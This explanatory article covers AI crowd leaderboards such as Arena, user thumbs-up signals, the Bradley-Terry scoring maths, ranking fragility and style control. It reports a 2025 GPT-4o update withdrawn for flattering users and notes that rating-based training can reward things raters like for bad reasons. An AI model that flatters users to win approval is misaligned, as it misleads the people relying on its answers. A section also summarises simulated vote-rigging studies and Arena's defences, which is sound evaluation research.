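# Crowd preference leaderboards and user satisfaction as market signals for AI

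## What crowd votes and thumbs-up ratings are, and who acts on them

A crowd preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on many users' choices between pairs of answers. The rankings that get the most attention cover large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The largest is Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena), which began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and is now a company. Satisfaction signals are the private counterpart, data that a chatbot's maker collects on whether users liked what they got, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button or how often people come back. Both are cheap to collect because users give their judgments for free while doing something else. Developers use them to decide what to train and release, and buyers consult the public rankings when deciding what to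 pay for.

### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose someone wants a polite but firm email to a landlord about a broken boiler. They type the request, called a prompt, into Arena's website. The site passes it to two models and shows both answers without naming the models. The user votes for the better email, and the site names the models only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes these steps, and each such comparison is called a battle. A user who keeps chatting after the vote gets two newly drawn models for the next answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a user who could not choose could also keep chatting with the same pair, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

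Arena keeps the models' names hidden so that their reputations cannot sway votes. Users can also choose the two models themselves, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", since a user can simply ask a model who made it.

Arena asks people to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of Arena's founders, explained in *In the Arena*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, that people find it hard to give an answer an absolute rating and much easier to say which of two they prefer. An email to a landlord also has no correct version to mark it against. However, each vote carries very little information. It records which email won, but not why, by how much, or whether the winner was any good. Arena compensates by collecting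 many votes and feeding them into the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into one strength number per model, the Arena score.

Users give thumbs-up ratings inside the product they are rating. A tenant who asks ChatGPT to write an email gets one answer and may or may not click the thumb beneath it. The tenant usually has no second email to compare it with and knows whose product it is. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adds up these clicks over many users and considers them alongside usage patterns and occasional side-by-side choices, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the email may have been well written or it may have told the tenant that they were entirely in the right.

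### Who votes, and on what

People come to Arena mainly because it lets them use expensive models for free, and many never vote. Chiang and his co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos told Latent Space that those who did vote were early adopters and people who enjoyed the game of it, and that 20 to 30% of them were developers with programming questions. Angelopoulos acknowledged that they were not a cross-section of the public, saying, "We represent the people that come and vote." When the data-labelling company Scale AI launched a rival voting leaderboard in September 2025, it promised separate rankings by region, profession and age group, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). However, its voters were also unpaid and attracted by free access to expensive models.

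The topics on Arena are much more varied than the people who use it. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts that Arena had received by January 2024 into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. About 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Programming has kept its large share. As of 22 November 2026, Arena had classified a third of the votes behind its text ranking (3,086,586) under software and IT services.

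In the 2024 data, the average battle had 1.3 turns, so most voters sent one message, read two replies of perhaps 200 words each, and voted. Replies have probably grown longer since then, but the basic situation is the same. Someone who asks for an email to their landlord, for example, judges it before sending it and can vote without checking whether its claims about tenancy law are true.

Chiang and colleagues ran a small test of how much the lack of checking matters. They had Berkeley graduate students act as experts and judge answers from crowd battles between GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's best model at the time, and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer, and spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts with a search engine. The crowd's vote matched an individual expert's in 73 to 83% of cases, while the two experts matched each other in 79% of cases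 for one pair of models and 90% for the other. The researchers took this as a sign that the votes are of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement with the experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The crowd's errors also tended to favor the weaker model. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, in 89% and 87% of battles, while the crowd did so in only 81%. Unchecked voting therefore kept these models in the same order but narrowed the gap between them. That is reassuring for models this far apart, but less so for today's leading models, which are close together and whose mistakes are probably harder to spot than those of a small model from 2023.

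### Ratings as training material

Developers use votes and clicks to train models as well as to describe finished ones, which makes these signals more important. A language model learns first from a huge body of text, then from examples of good answers, and then by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's description of this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a rating, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward signal. In practice there are several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight the developer gives each one shapes how the finished model behaves.

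A model writes far too many answers during training for people to rate them all. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. The reward model then scores the rest. It tends to give high scores to whatever the raters tended to like, including things they liked for bad reasons. Arena's votes can also enter this process, because the company shares some of its users' feedback with model developers to help them build better models, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

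Before releasing a new version of a model, developers try it on real users with an A/B test. A small, randomly chosen group gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the developer compares the two groups on measures such as the share of thumbs-up clicks. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups most likely comes from the new version. But the test can only detect differences in what the developer chose to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o after a favourable A/B test. Three days after the rollout finished, it began withdrawing the update because it flattered users.

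### Resolution and coverage

A restaurant's star rating can mislead in two separate ways. The first is a problem of resolution, the smallest difference between two restaurants, or two models, that a signal can reliably show. If one restaurant averages 4.5 stars from thirty reviews and its neighbour averages 4.4, nobody should choose between them on that basis, because two unhappy diners could reverse the order. The second is a problem of coverage, the range of situations and behaviours that the people or systems doing the judging ever see. Diners see only the dining room, so they can't tell whether the kitchen keeps its chicken cold enough, and someone who falls ill two days later may blame something else. Collecting more reviews from diners improves resolution but not coverage.

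A popular chatbot collects so many thumbs-up clicks that its developer can detect a tiny change in how often users are pleased. But each click comes from someone who has seen a single conversation, usually before acting on the advice in it. Experts who check facts, like those Chiang and colleagues employed, know more about the answers they rate, but they take three to five minutes per battle. At that rate, a thousand battles would take one expert 50 to 80 hours, so a panel will rarely produce enough judgments to separate two models of similar strength.

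Arena's vote count, the figure that impresses people, affects only how finely its rankings can distinguish models, not how much the rankings cover. Chiang and colleagues warned in 2024 that prompts typed into a chat website might not resemble the use of models in business or specialised fields, and said that they had measured helpfulness but not safety. Arena has since added rankings for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools, and scores those partly by means other than votes.

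### Who acts on the numbers

Developers are the first to act on crowd votes, often before the public has heard of the model. Since March 2024, Arena has let them enter private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that appear in battles under a code name. Arena tells its users that companies try many variations before a release and that votes can influence which ones go forward. It adds a variant's score to the public ranking, under the official name, only if the company decides to release that model and it meets Arena's policy. A developer can therefore use the votes to choose among variants while the scores of the others stay private.

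The published table gives journalists and investors a single score that shows which model is ahead, which is rare in this field. According to Latent Space, by 2024 the Arena score had become a more familiar citation for many people than the standard academic tests, and leading developers were quoting it themselves. It is harder to establish how much investors in AI companies rely on it. Those who have praised it most warmly in public own part of the company behind it, so their accounts may be right but are not disinterested. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) wrote for the venture firm a16z that OpenAI, Google and xAI all use Arena's voters to test their models. Felicis, another shareholder, described businesses that use Arena's evaluations to guide high-stakes deployments.

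Buyers also use these rankings, from companies choosing a model for customer service to individuals choosing a subscription. Arena now designs its ranking with them in mind and lists a typical cost per task beside each score. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model. Further down, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502 at 24 cents per task, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1,498 at one cent. A buyer who took the table at face value would choose Gemini 3.8 Flash over Claude Fable 5.2, which may well be right for everyday chat. For other uses, the buyer would need to know whether four points is a real difference and whether people voting on short chats ever encounter what the extra 23 cents pays for.

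### From student project to a $3.1 billion company

A Berkeley group called LMSYS started Arena to let the public judge chatbots, because it had no good way to show that its own, Vicuna, was better than the others appearing every week. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post from that May, ranked nine freely available models on 4,700 votes from the first week. Vicuna came top, though by November 2026 it had fallen to 393rd of 427. Interest fell after the launch, and Angelopoulos recalled that for a while the project did not look promising. By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and competition between the big developers drove its growth from there.

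The project became a company in 2025. It had not settled on a business model at that point, although charging developers for evaluations was one option, as Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported. That September it took the option. The new service, AI Evaluations, sells model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models fare with Arena's users, together with samples of the underlying feedback so that customers can check the results. Sales grew very quickly:

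| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | no new figure |
| October 2026 | over $100 million | $3.1 billion |

The January and October figures accompanied funding rounds of $150 million and $200 million (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena's chief executive concedes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) that the revenue is less secure than subscriptions would be, because customers pay according to use.

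That chief executive is Angelopoulos. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), he reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month. By October the company put its audience at tens of millions, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). As of 22 November, the text ranking used only 9,241,799 votes. The rest presumably concern images, video and code, or come from modes that do not count toward the ranking.

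Arena therefore earns its money from some of the same developers whose models it ranks. When it launched the paid service under its earlier name, LMArena, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to keep the public leaderboard free. The battle procedure partly supports that promise, because voters who do not know whose answer they are reading cannot favour a paying customer. But it does not prevent the company from favouring customers in its own decisions, such as how many private variants a developer may test and how much of the voting data the developer receives.

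## How votes become a ranking, and how few votes can change it

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things compared in pairs. The model uses the gap between two competitors' scores to predict how often one will beat the other. It can also rank tennis players or basketball teams.

### From wins and losses to a score

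Arena fits the formula with logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how. Each battle becomes a row of numbers with one column per model. The model on the left of the screen gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and every model that did not take part gets 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. Arena can add further columns, for example for the length of the answers, but in the basic version the regression has just one coefficient, β, for each model. The chance that the left-hand model L beats the right-hand model R is then

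$$P(L \text{ beats } R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_L-\beta_R)}}$$

A computer searches for the coefficients that make the votes people cast as probable as possible. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, because the weak opponent was likely to lose anyway.

Adding the same amount to every coefficient changes none of these probabilities, so the scale needs a fixed point. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe a version in which Arena fixed an open model called Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 points. Arena also stretches the coefficients, by about 174 points per unit, onto the scale that chess players use. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula on that scale, where a model's rating is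 R:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

For a 100-point lead, the power of ten is 0.562, so the predicted win rate is 1 divided by 1.562, or 64%. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 50%. The table shows how many direct votes between two models it takes to distinguish leads of different sizes from a tie at 95% confidence.

| Lead in points | Expected share of battles won | Direct votes needed |
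|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 4 | 50.6% | about 29,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | about 460,000 |

The last column is based on two equally good models. In n votes, 95% of the time each model's share will fall within 0.98/√n of 50%. A 10-point lead raises the expected share by only 1.44 percentage points, so it takes about 4,600 votes to make chance variation that small. Even then, a model with a real 10-point lead would exceed that range only about half the time, because its observed share will fall below 51.4% as often as above it. Detecting the lead 80% of the time takes around 9,500 votes.

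Arena rarely has that many direct votes between two particular models. The 427 models in its text ranking make about 91,000 possible pairs, so the ranking's 9.2 million votes average roughly 100 per pair. Many pairs have no direct votes. The regression compensates by using common opponents. If A beats C more often than B does, A will score higher than B even if nobody has compared the two. This uses votes very efficiently, but it assumes that one number per model is enough to predict which of two models will win.

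Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game without revisiting earlier games. The winner takes points from the loser, and the more surprising the result, the more points it takes. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A fixed AI model's skill doesn't change, but under Elo its rating would keep shifting with the most recent votes. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that such a running score never settles on the true value, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does, provided that a true value exists.

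The formula also does not cover ties. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts each decisive vote twice so that every battle has the same weight. Ties therefore bring models' scores closer together. When Arena leaves ties out of its late-2026 text ranking, the leading models lose about a quarter of their votes and the gap between first and tenth place widens from 29 points to 36, although the top eight stay in the same order.

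### How wide the margins are

Arena prints a 95% confidence interval with each score, such as 1,522 ± 5. If Arena collected fresh votes many times from the same kind of users, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce. Until July 2025, Arena estimated these intervals by redrawing its votes at random many times and recalculating the ranking each time. It then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same answer with far less computing, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

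The margins shrink slowly as votes accumulate. In Arena's tables from late 2026, a model with 605 votes has a margin of ±25 points, one with 2,927 votes has ±12, and one with 14,330 has ±6. The margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes for a model to appear on the leaderboard, which by this rule gives a margin of about ±20.

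New models have the fewest votes and often rank at the top. In one late-2026 version of Arena's text ranking, Google models held the first two places, with 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779 votes. Those figures don't show which was better. Arena now makes this uncertainty easier to see by printing a "rank spread" next to each model's place. The best rank a model could have is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The bottom of the leader's interval was 1,516, and two other models' intervals reached above that, so its spread was 1 to 3. The tenth-place model's spread was 4 to 21.

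This replaced a rule, described by Chiang and colleagues, that gave every model the best place its interval allowed, so several could share first. Under that rule, the third-placed model in the same table, 15 points behind the leader, would also have counted as first. The current display is less misleading, but it still treats each interval separately. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the model's true score, about 21 of the 427 intervals miss. Chiang and colleagues noted that a ranking strictly requires wider intervals that hold for all models together.

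The buyer in the previous section was weighing a four-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models at that level have margins of error of about four or five points each, so the votes do not show which model people prefer. Even if the four-point gap were real, Claude would win only 506 of every 1,000 battles. More votes would settle whether the lead exists, but a buyer might reasonably ignore a lead that small.

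### What one number leaves out

An overall score averages results from very different requests. Chiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 sample prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% of the time on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate of each win rate, but the difference is far too large to be chance. A buyer would have had a very good reason to pay for GPT-4 to write games, but little reason to pay for it to recommend films.

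Arena also publishes separate rankings for subjects such as law, medicine and software, each based on only part of the votes. In November 2025 it added one for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of the total. Arena reports that these prompts separate the models more sharply. But fewer votes mean wider margins of error, and the models may also be closer together on a given subject. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in the overall text ranking, for example, shrinks to one point in the software ranking. In another of Arena's narrower tables, the first-placed model had 1,022 votes, a margin of error of ±19 and a rank spread of 1 to 13. A buyer with a specific use in mind therefore has to choose between the overall ranking, which is more precise, and a subject ranking, which is more relevant but less certain.

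The score also hides disagreement between voters. A 51.4% win rate may mean that voters hardly care which answer they get, or that they split into two groups with strong and opposite preferences, such as half wanting the short email to the landlord and half wanting the thorough one. When the experts who checked battles for Chiang and colleagues disagreed with each other, it was mostly because the prompt had no correct answer and either reply was defensible. The average would be a poor guide for a company whose customers all belong to one group.

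Conflicting tastes can even produce a cycle. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of voters. The first group ranks the models A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. The Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts that every battle is a coin toss, although each one has a two-to-one favourite.

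It is hard to know how common such cycles are among leading models, because the published scores average them away. Chiang and colleagues knew that the formula is only an approximation and calculated their margins with a method that remains valid when the formula is wrong. But those margins only describe how precisely Arena has estimated the best-fitting single score for each model, and these scores may still fit the votes badly.

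### Correcting for who meets whom

When the formula is only approximate, the scores depend on how often each pair of models meets. If the three models in the cycle met equally often, they would tie. If Arena showed A against B ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, the A-B votes would dominate the fit. A plain regression would then put A about 100 points above B, with C halfway between them, even though no voter had changed their mind.

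Arena prevents this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pairing comes up, so a rare pairing has as much influence as a common one. In the example, this brings all three models back to the same score. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, the weights would not be needed, because uneven sampling would affect only the width of the margins.

Arena has good reasons to sample models unevenly. It learns more from a battle between two models of unknown relative strength than from another battle between two that have met thousands of times. Chiang and colleagues simulated a rule that picks the pairs expected to reduce the margins of error most. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate how often each model beats each of the others with the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. People also want quick results on new releases.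 Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentioned showing new and leading models more often in the version in force that April. The current version says only that sampling is typically uniform, with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for users' experience.

Weighting makes the scores less precise when a few battles stand in for many, because the random variation in those few counts for more. After Arena adopted an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, the margins of error widened and more models tied. Arena states in its policy that the scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling, but weighting cannot replace missing votes between two models that never met, for instance because Arena retired one before the other arrived. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such removals make the ranking less reliable, as part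 of a wider complaint about fairness between companies.

Arena can also change the mix of votes by collecting them somewhere new. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, so Arena added a column to the regression for each bias to remove its effect. The extra votes make the margins narrower, but the margins do not reflect that scores from before and after the change measure slightly different things.

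### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes one would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that contribute most, and recalculated the whole ranking to check whether the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method may miss cases where deleting even fewer votes would change the order.

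Deleting two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places. In both of the deleted battles, one of them had lost to a much weaker model. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. When the researchers had GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. The voters may have misclicked, judged carelessly, or wanted something else.

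Such upsets move scores more than expected results do, because a vote's effect is proportional to how surprising it is. Even so, deleting one very surprising loss raises the score of a model with 5,000 votes by only about an eighth of a point. Two votes could decide first place because the two previews had almost the same score.

When the researchers deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader lost first place in 23 of 100 trials, as one would expect from a near-tie. The ranking that allows for margins was harder to change, with 29 deletions needed to bring another model into the group sharing first place. Basketball rankings were also fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team.

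The close scores at the top only partly explain why the ranking is so sensitive to a few votes. When the researchers removed the second-placed model from the data to give the leader a clearer lead, deleting 38 votes was enough to change the leader. With the second- to fifth-placed models removed, it took 63 deletions, or about 0.1% of the votes. The researchers argue that this matters because ordinary margins of error assume that votes are independent draws from one population. On Arena, the same people vote repeatedly on whatever prompts they bring. A margin of error estimates how much a score would vary with a different random sample of votes, while the deletion test checks whether the result depends on a few particular votes.

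Rankings seem harder to change when the questions are carefully written and the judges are experts. MT-bench, a set of 80 purpose-written questions, has 3,355 judgments from experts, most of them graduate students. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of those judgments, or 2.7%. But MT-bench compared only six models, so some of that stability probably comes from larger gaps between them. Replacing people with an AI judge made no consistent difference to stability.

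These were older votes, and the live ranking now has far more in total. But how easily a few votes can change a close race depends on how many votes the top models have, and new leaders have few. The Google model that led by four points in late 2026 had 4,273 votes. By the arithmetic above, deleting about fifty of its wins over evenly matched opponents would have erased the lead.

### Rigged votes and Arena's defences

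People can add votes to Arena, though they can't delete them. The main obstacle to promoting a particular model is that the models are anonymous, but software can identify them from their answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models from the leaderboard and found that software could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time. Models differ in their wording, and even simple statistics can detect the differences. The team, which included Arena's founders Angelopoulos and Chiang, ran its attacks only in a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes.

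In that simulation, raising the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes. The target model appears in only a small share of battles, so the 696 votes required about 45,000 visits to the voting page and the 3,127 required about 206,000. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost around $440 if Arena had no defences, but it has always had some.

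Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can promote a chosen model even in battles where it doesn't appear. Because the regression estimates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can shift a rival's score and so change the chosen model's place. In their simulation, which also used about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about four places on average if the attacker acted only when it appeared, and by about ten if the attacker used every battle. Smaller gains took only hundreds of votes. The promoted models were mostly far from the top of a table of 129, where scores can lie close together, so gaining ten places there is probably much easier than gaining ten near the top. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and an attacker who could not always tell which model wrote which answer, the average gains were three to five places.

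Most defences make it harder to cast many votes. When the first of these studies appeared in January 2025, Arena already limited each user's activity and tried to block bots, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. An attacker then needs many accounts, each of which takes money or effort to set up. Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of this check on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves. At one setting, it caught 13 of the second group and wrongly flagged one normal user. Both manipulation studies found that an attacker who mostly votes like an ordinary user is much harder to catch.

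Another possible defence is to discard votes that contradict the existing ranking. Min and colleagues tested this, and their most effective attacks still gained six or seven places at the strictest setting. This defence could also discard honest votes. The two votes that decided first place in the GPT-4 example contradicted the existing ranking, and as far as anyone knows they were honest. A leaderboard that discarded such votes would look more stable, but it would be slow to correct errors in its ranking.

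Arena has tightened its filters since then. In July 2025, it began limiting how many votes it accepts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also started using a language model to find conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September it added a filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to all votes. The January change barely moved the rankings, which suggests that the votes it caught had not been distorting them much. Both simulations predate these changes, so shifting the rankings may now take more votes than it did in the simulations.

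Arena told the researchers in 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is some evidence that there were none, but a careful attempt would be difficult to notice. Outsiders can check part of the process because the company, then called LMArena, published its ranking code and sets of past votes to run it on. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders cannot reproduce the full live ranking or check whether its filters removed the right votes.

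## How length and formatting win votes, and what style control removes

Arena's filters target careless and dishonest votes, but honest voters may also favor the longer, tidier answer because they can see length and formatting at once, while checking which answer is right takes work. By August 2024 this seemed to be affecting the ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus, although many people who used these models thought Claude was better. Arena responded by introducing style control, which estimates the effect of length and formatting on votes and removes it from the scores.

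### Four extra columns

Li and colleagues added four columns to the regression that turns votes into scores. One is for the length of the answers in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other three are for headers, bold passages and lists, which models write in Markdown, a simple notation that chat websites display as formatting. For each feature *f*, the column holds the difference between answers A and B divided by their sum:

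$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get a value of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The researchers then normalise each feature, which means rescaling it so that its typical spread across all battles equals one. The chance that A wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\right]}}$$

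The β terms are the strengths of the two models, as before. The z terms are the four normalised features, and the γ terms are the style coefficients that measure how strongly each feature sways votes. Each model has its own β, but all models share the same four γs.

Suppose A writes a 600-token email to the landlord, B writes a 400-token one, and the formatting is identical. The length feature is (600 − 400)/1,000, or 0.2. The published length coefficient, 0.249, applies after this feature is divided by its typical spread. If we assume a spread of 0.25, the 0.2 becomes 0.8, and length adds 0.8 × 0.249, or about 0.2, to the sum in the square brackets. If the two models are equally strong, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, an advantage of about 35 points on Arena's scale.

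If A's answers were always 50% longer than B's, the uncorrected ranking would put A 35 points ahead, and style control would give them equal scores. If A won only half its battles with these longer answers, style control would put it 35 points behind B.

The regression can separate length from strength only because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If it wins more often than usual when its answer is longer, the extra wins count towards the length coefficient. Style control then applies that coefficient to models that are always long-winded, which assumes that they gain from length at the same rate, though they may not.

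### Which models rose and fell

Length affected votes more than any of the formatting features. The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* gives length a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of normalised length therefore adds about 43 Arena points, while one unit each of lists, headers and bold text adds about 13 in total.

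Five models had shared sixth place before the correction. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth:

| Model | Rank without correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
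| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version. LMSYS listed Llama-3.1-405B, a very large open model from Meta, among those that rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same while three of the models beside it fell. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first. GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh on those prompts, and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from fifth to thirteenth.

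These changes fit the suspicion that presentation accounted for much of the small models' rank. They also match the anecdotes that prompted the work. That match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers knew beforehand which models people thought Arena had misplaced.

### Tone, emoji and a new default

By early 2025, the models on Arena seemed to be getting more cheerful. In response, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) extended style control to cover the number of emoji in an answer and its tone, which a Google model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. One answer rated very positive called a question about an actor's Doberman "very specific and delightful" and followed this with several paragraphs and some emoji.

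Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%, but very negative answers also beat negative ones in 65%. One possible reason is that tone can go together with correctness, as it does in two of the team's examples, though two examples prove little. The very negative answer bluntly tells a user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is correct. The negative answer scolds the user over the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong.

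Those win rates compare answers from different models and of different lengths. Once the regression accounts for both, tone matters much less than length. The coefficient is 0.238 for length, 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative tone and −0.004 for emoji. The correction still moved some well-known models. Grok-3 fell, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 that, according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Meta had customised for human preference. Claude 3.7, whose tone was more subdued, rose.

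Style control was optional at first. In 2024, Latent Space asked Arena's founders why it wasn't the default. They said that would mean "introducing your opinion" about what should count, though the interviewer pointed out that having no opinion is also an opinion. The founders also wondered about putting the question to a vote.

Arena had switched to style-controlled rankings by 26 August 2025. That day, it returned its web-search ranking to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there, and said it would study the effects specific to search. The text ranking kept style control, and its default view still includes it in late 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 1,527, for example, excludes the estimated effect of style.

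### Style in the votes of 2025 and 2026

Voters' taste for length and formatting has not faded much. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style coefficients in votes from April to July 2025. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a draft paper by a University of Toronto economist, compared 106,134 battles from summer 2024 with 135,634 from spring and summer 2025 and found that the answers, by contrast, had doubled in length. The average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18, and bullet points from 5 to 14.5.

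Style control cannot correct for a general increase in answer length. Its features measure one answer relative to the other, so if every model doubles the length of its answers, the features and the scores stay the same.

Liu (2026) tested how well votes could be predicted without reading the answers, using about 98,000 battles from Arena's 2025 release and 11 features, including word count, sentence length, bold text and number of paragraphs. Given one random win and one random loss, the resulting formula ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based on which models were competing. Word count also lost three quarters of its weight in these close battles, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important.

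Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant" is stronger than the evidence supports. A formula that is right 58.5% of the time misses most of what decides a close battle. Two models with the same average can also differ in how well they answer a particular prompt. If the better answer is longer because it is more complete, its length will predict the vote without causing it.

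Users of Scale AI's leaderboard, Showdown, also strongly preferred long answers, although its set-up is different. They chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers them a blind comparison between that model's next answer and another model's. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), most prompts were conversational and 12% were about coding, roughly half the share on Arena. Most users had voted three times or fewer. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%; the remaining results were ties or losses.

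Scale AI corrects for length, Markdown and how long each answer takes to load. The two answers appear side by side as the models write them, so users notice which is slower. Slower answers won more often. Scale suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful work, though it acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain the link.

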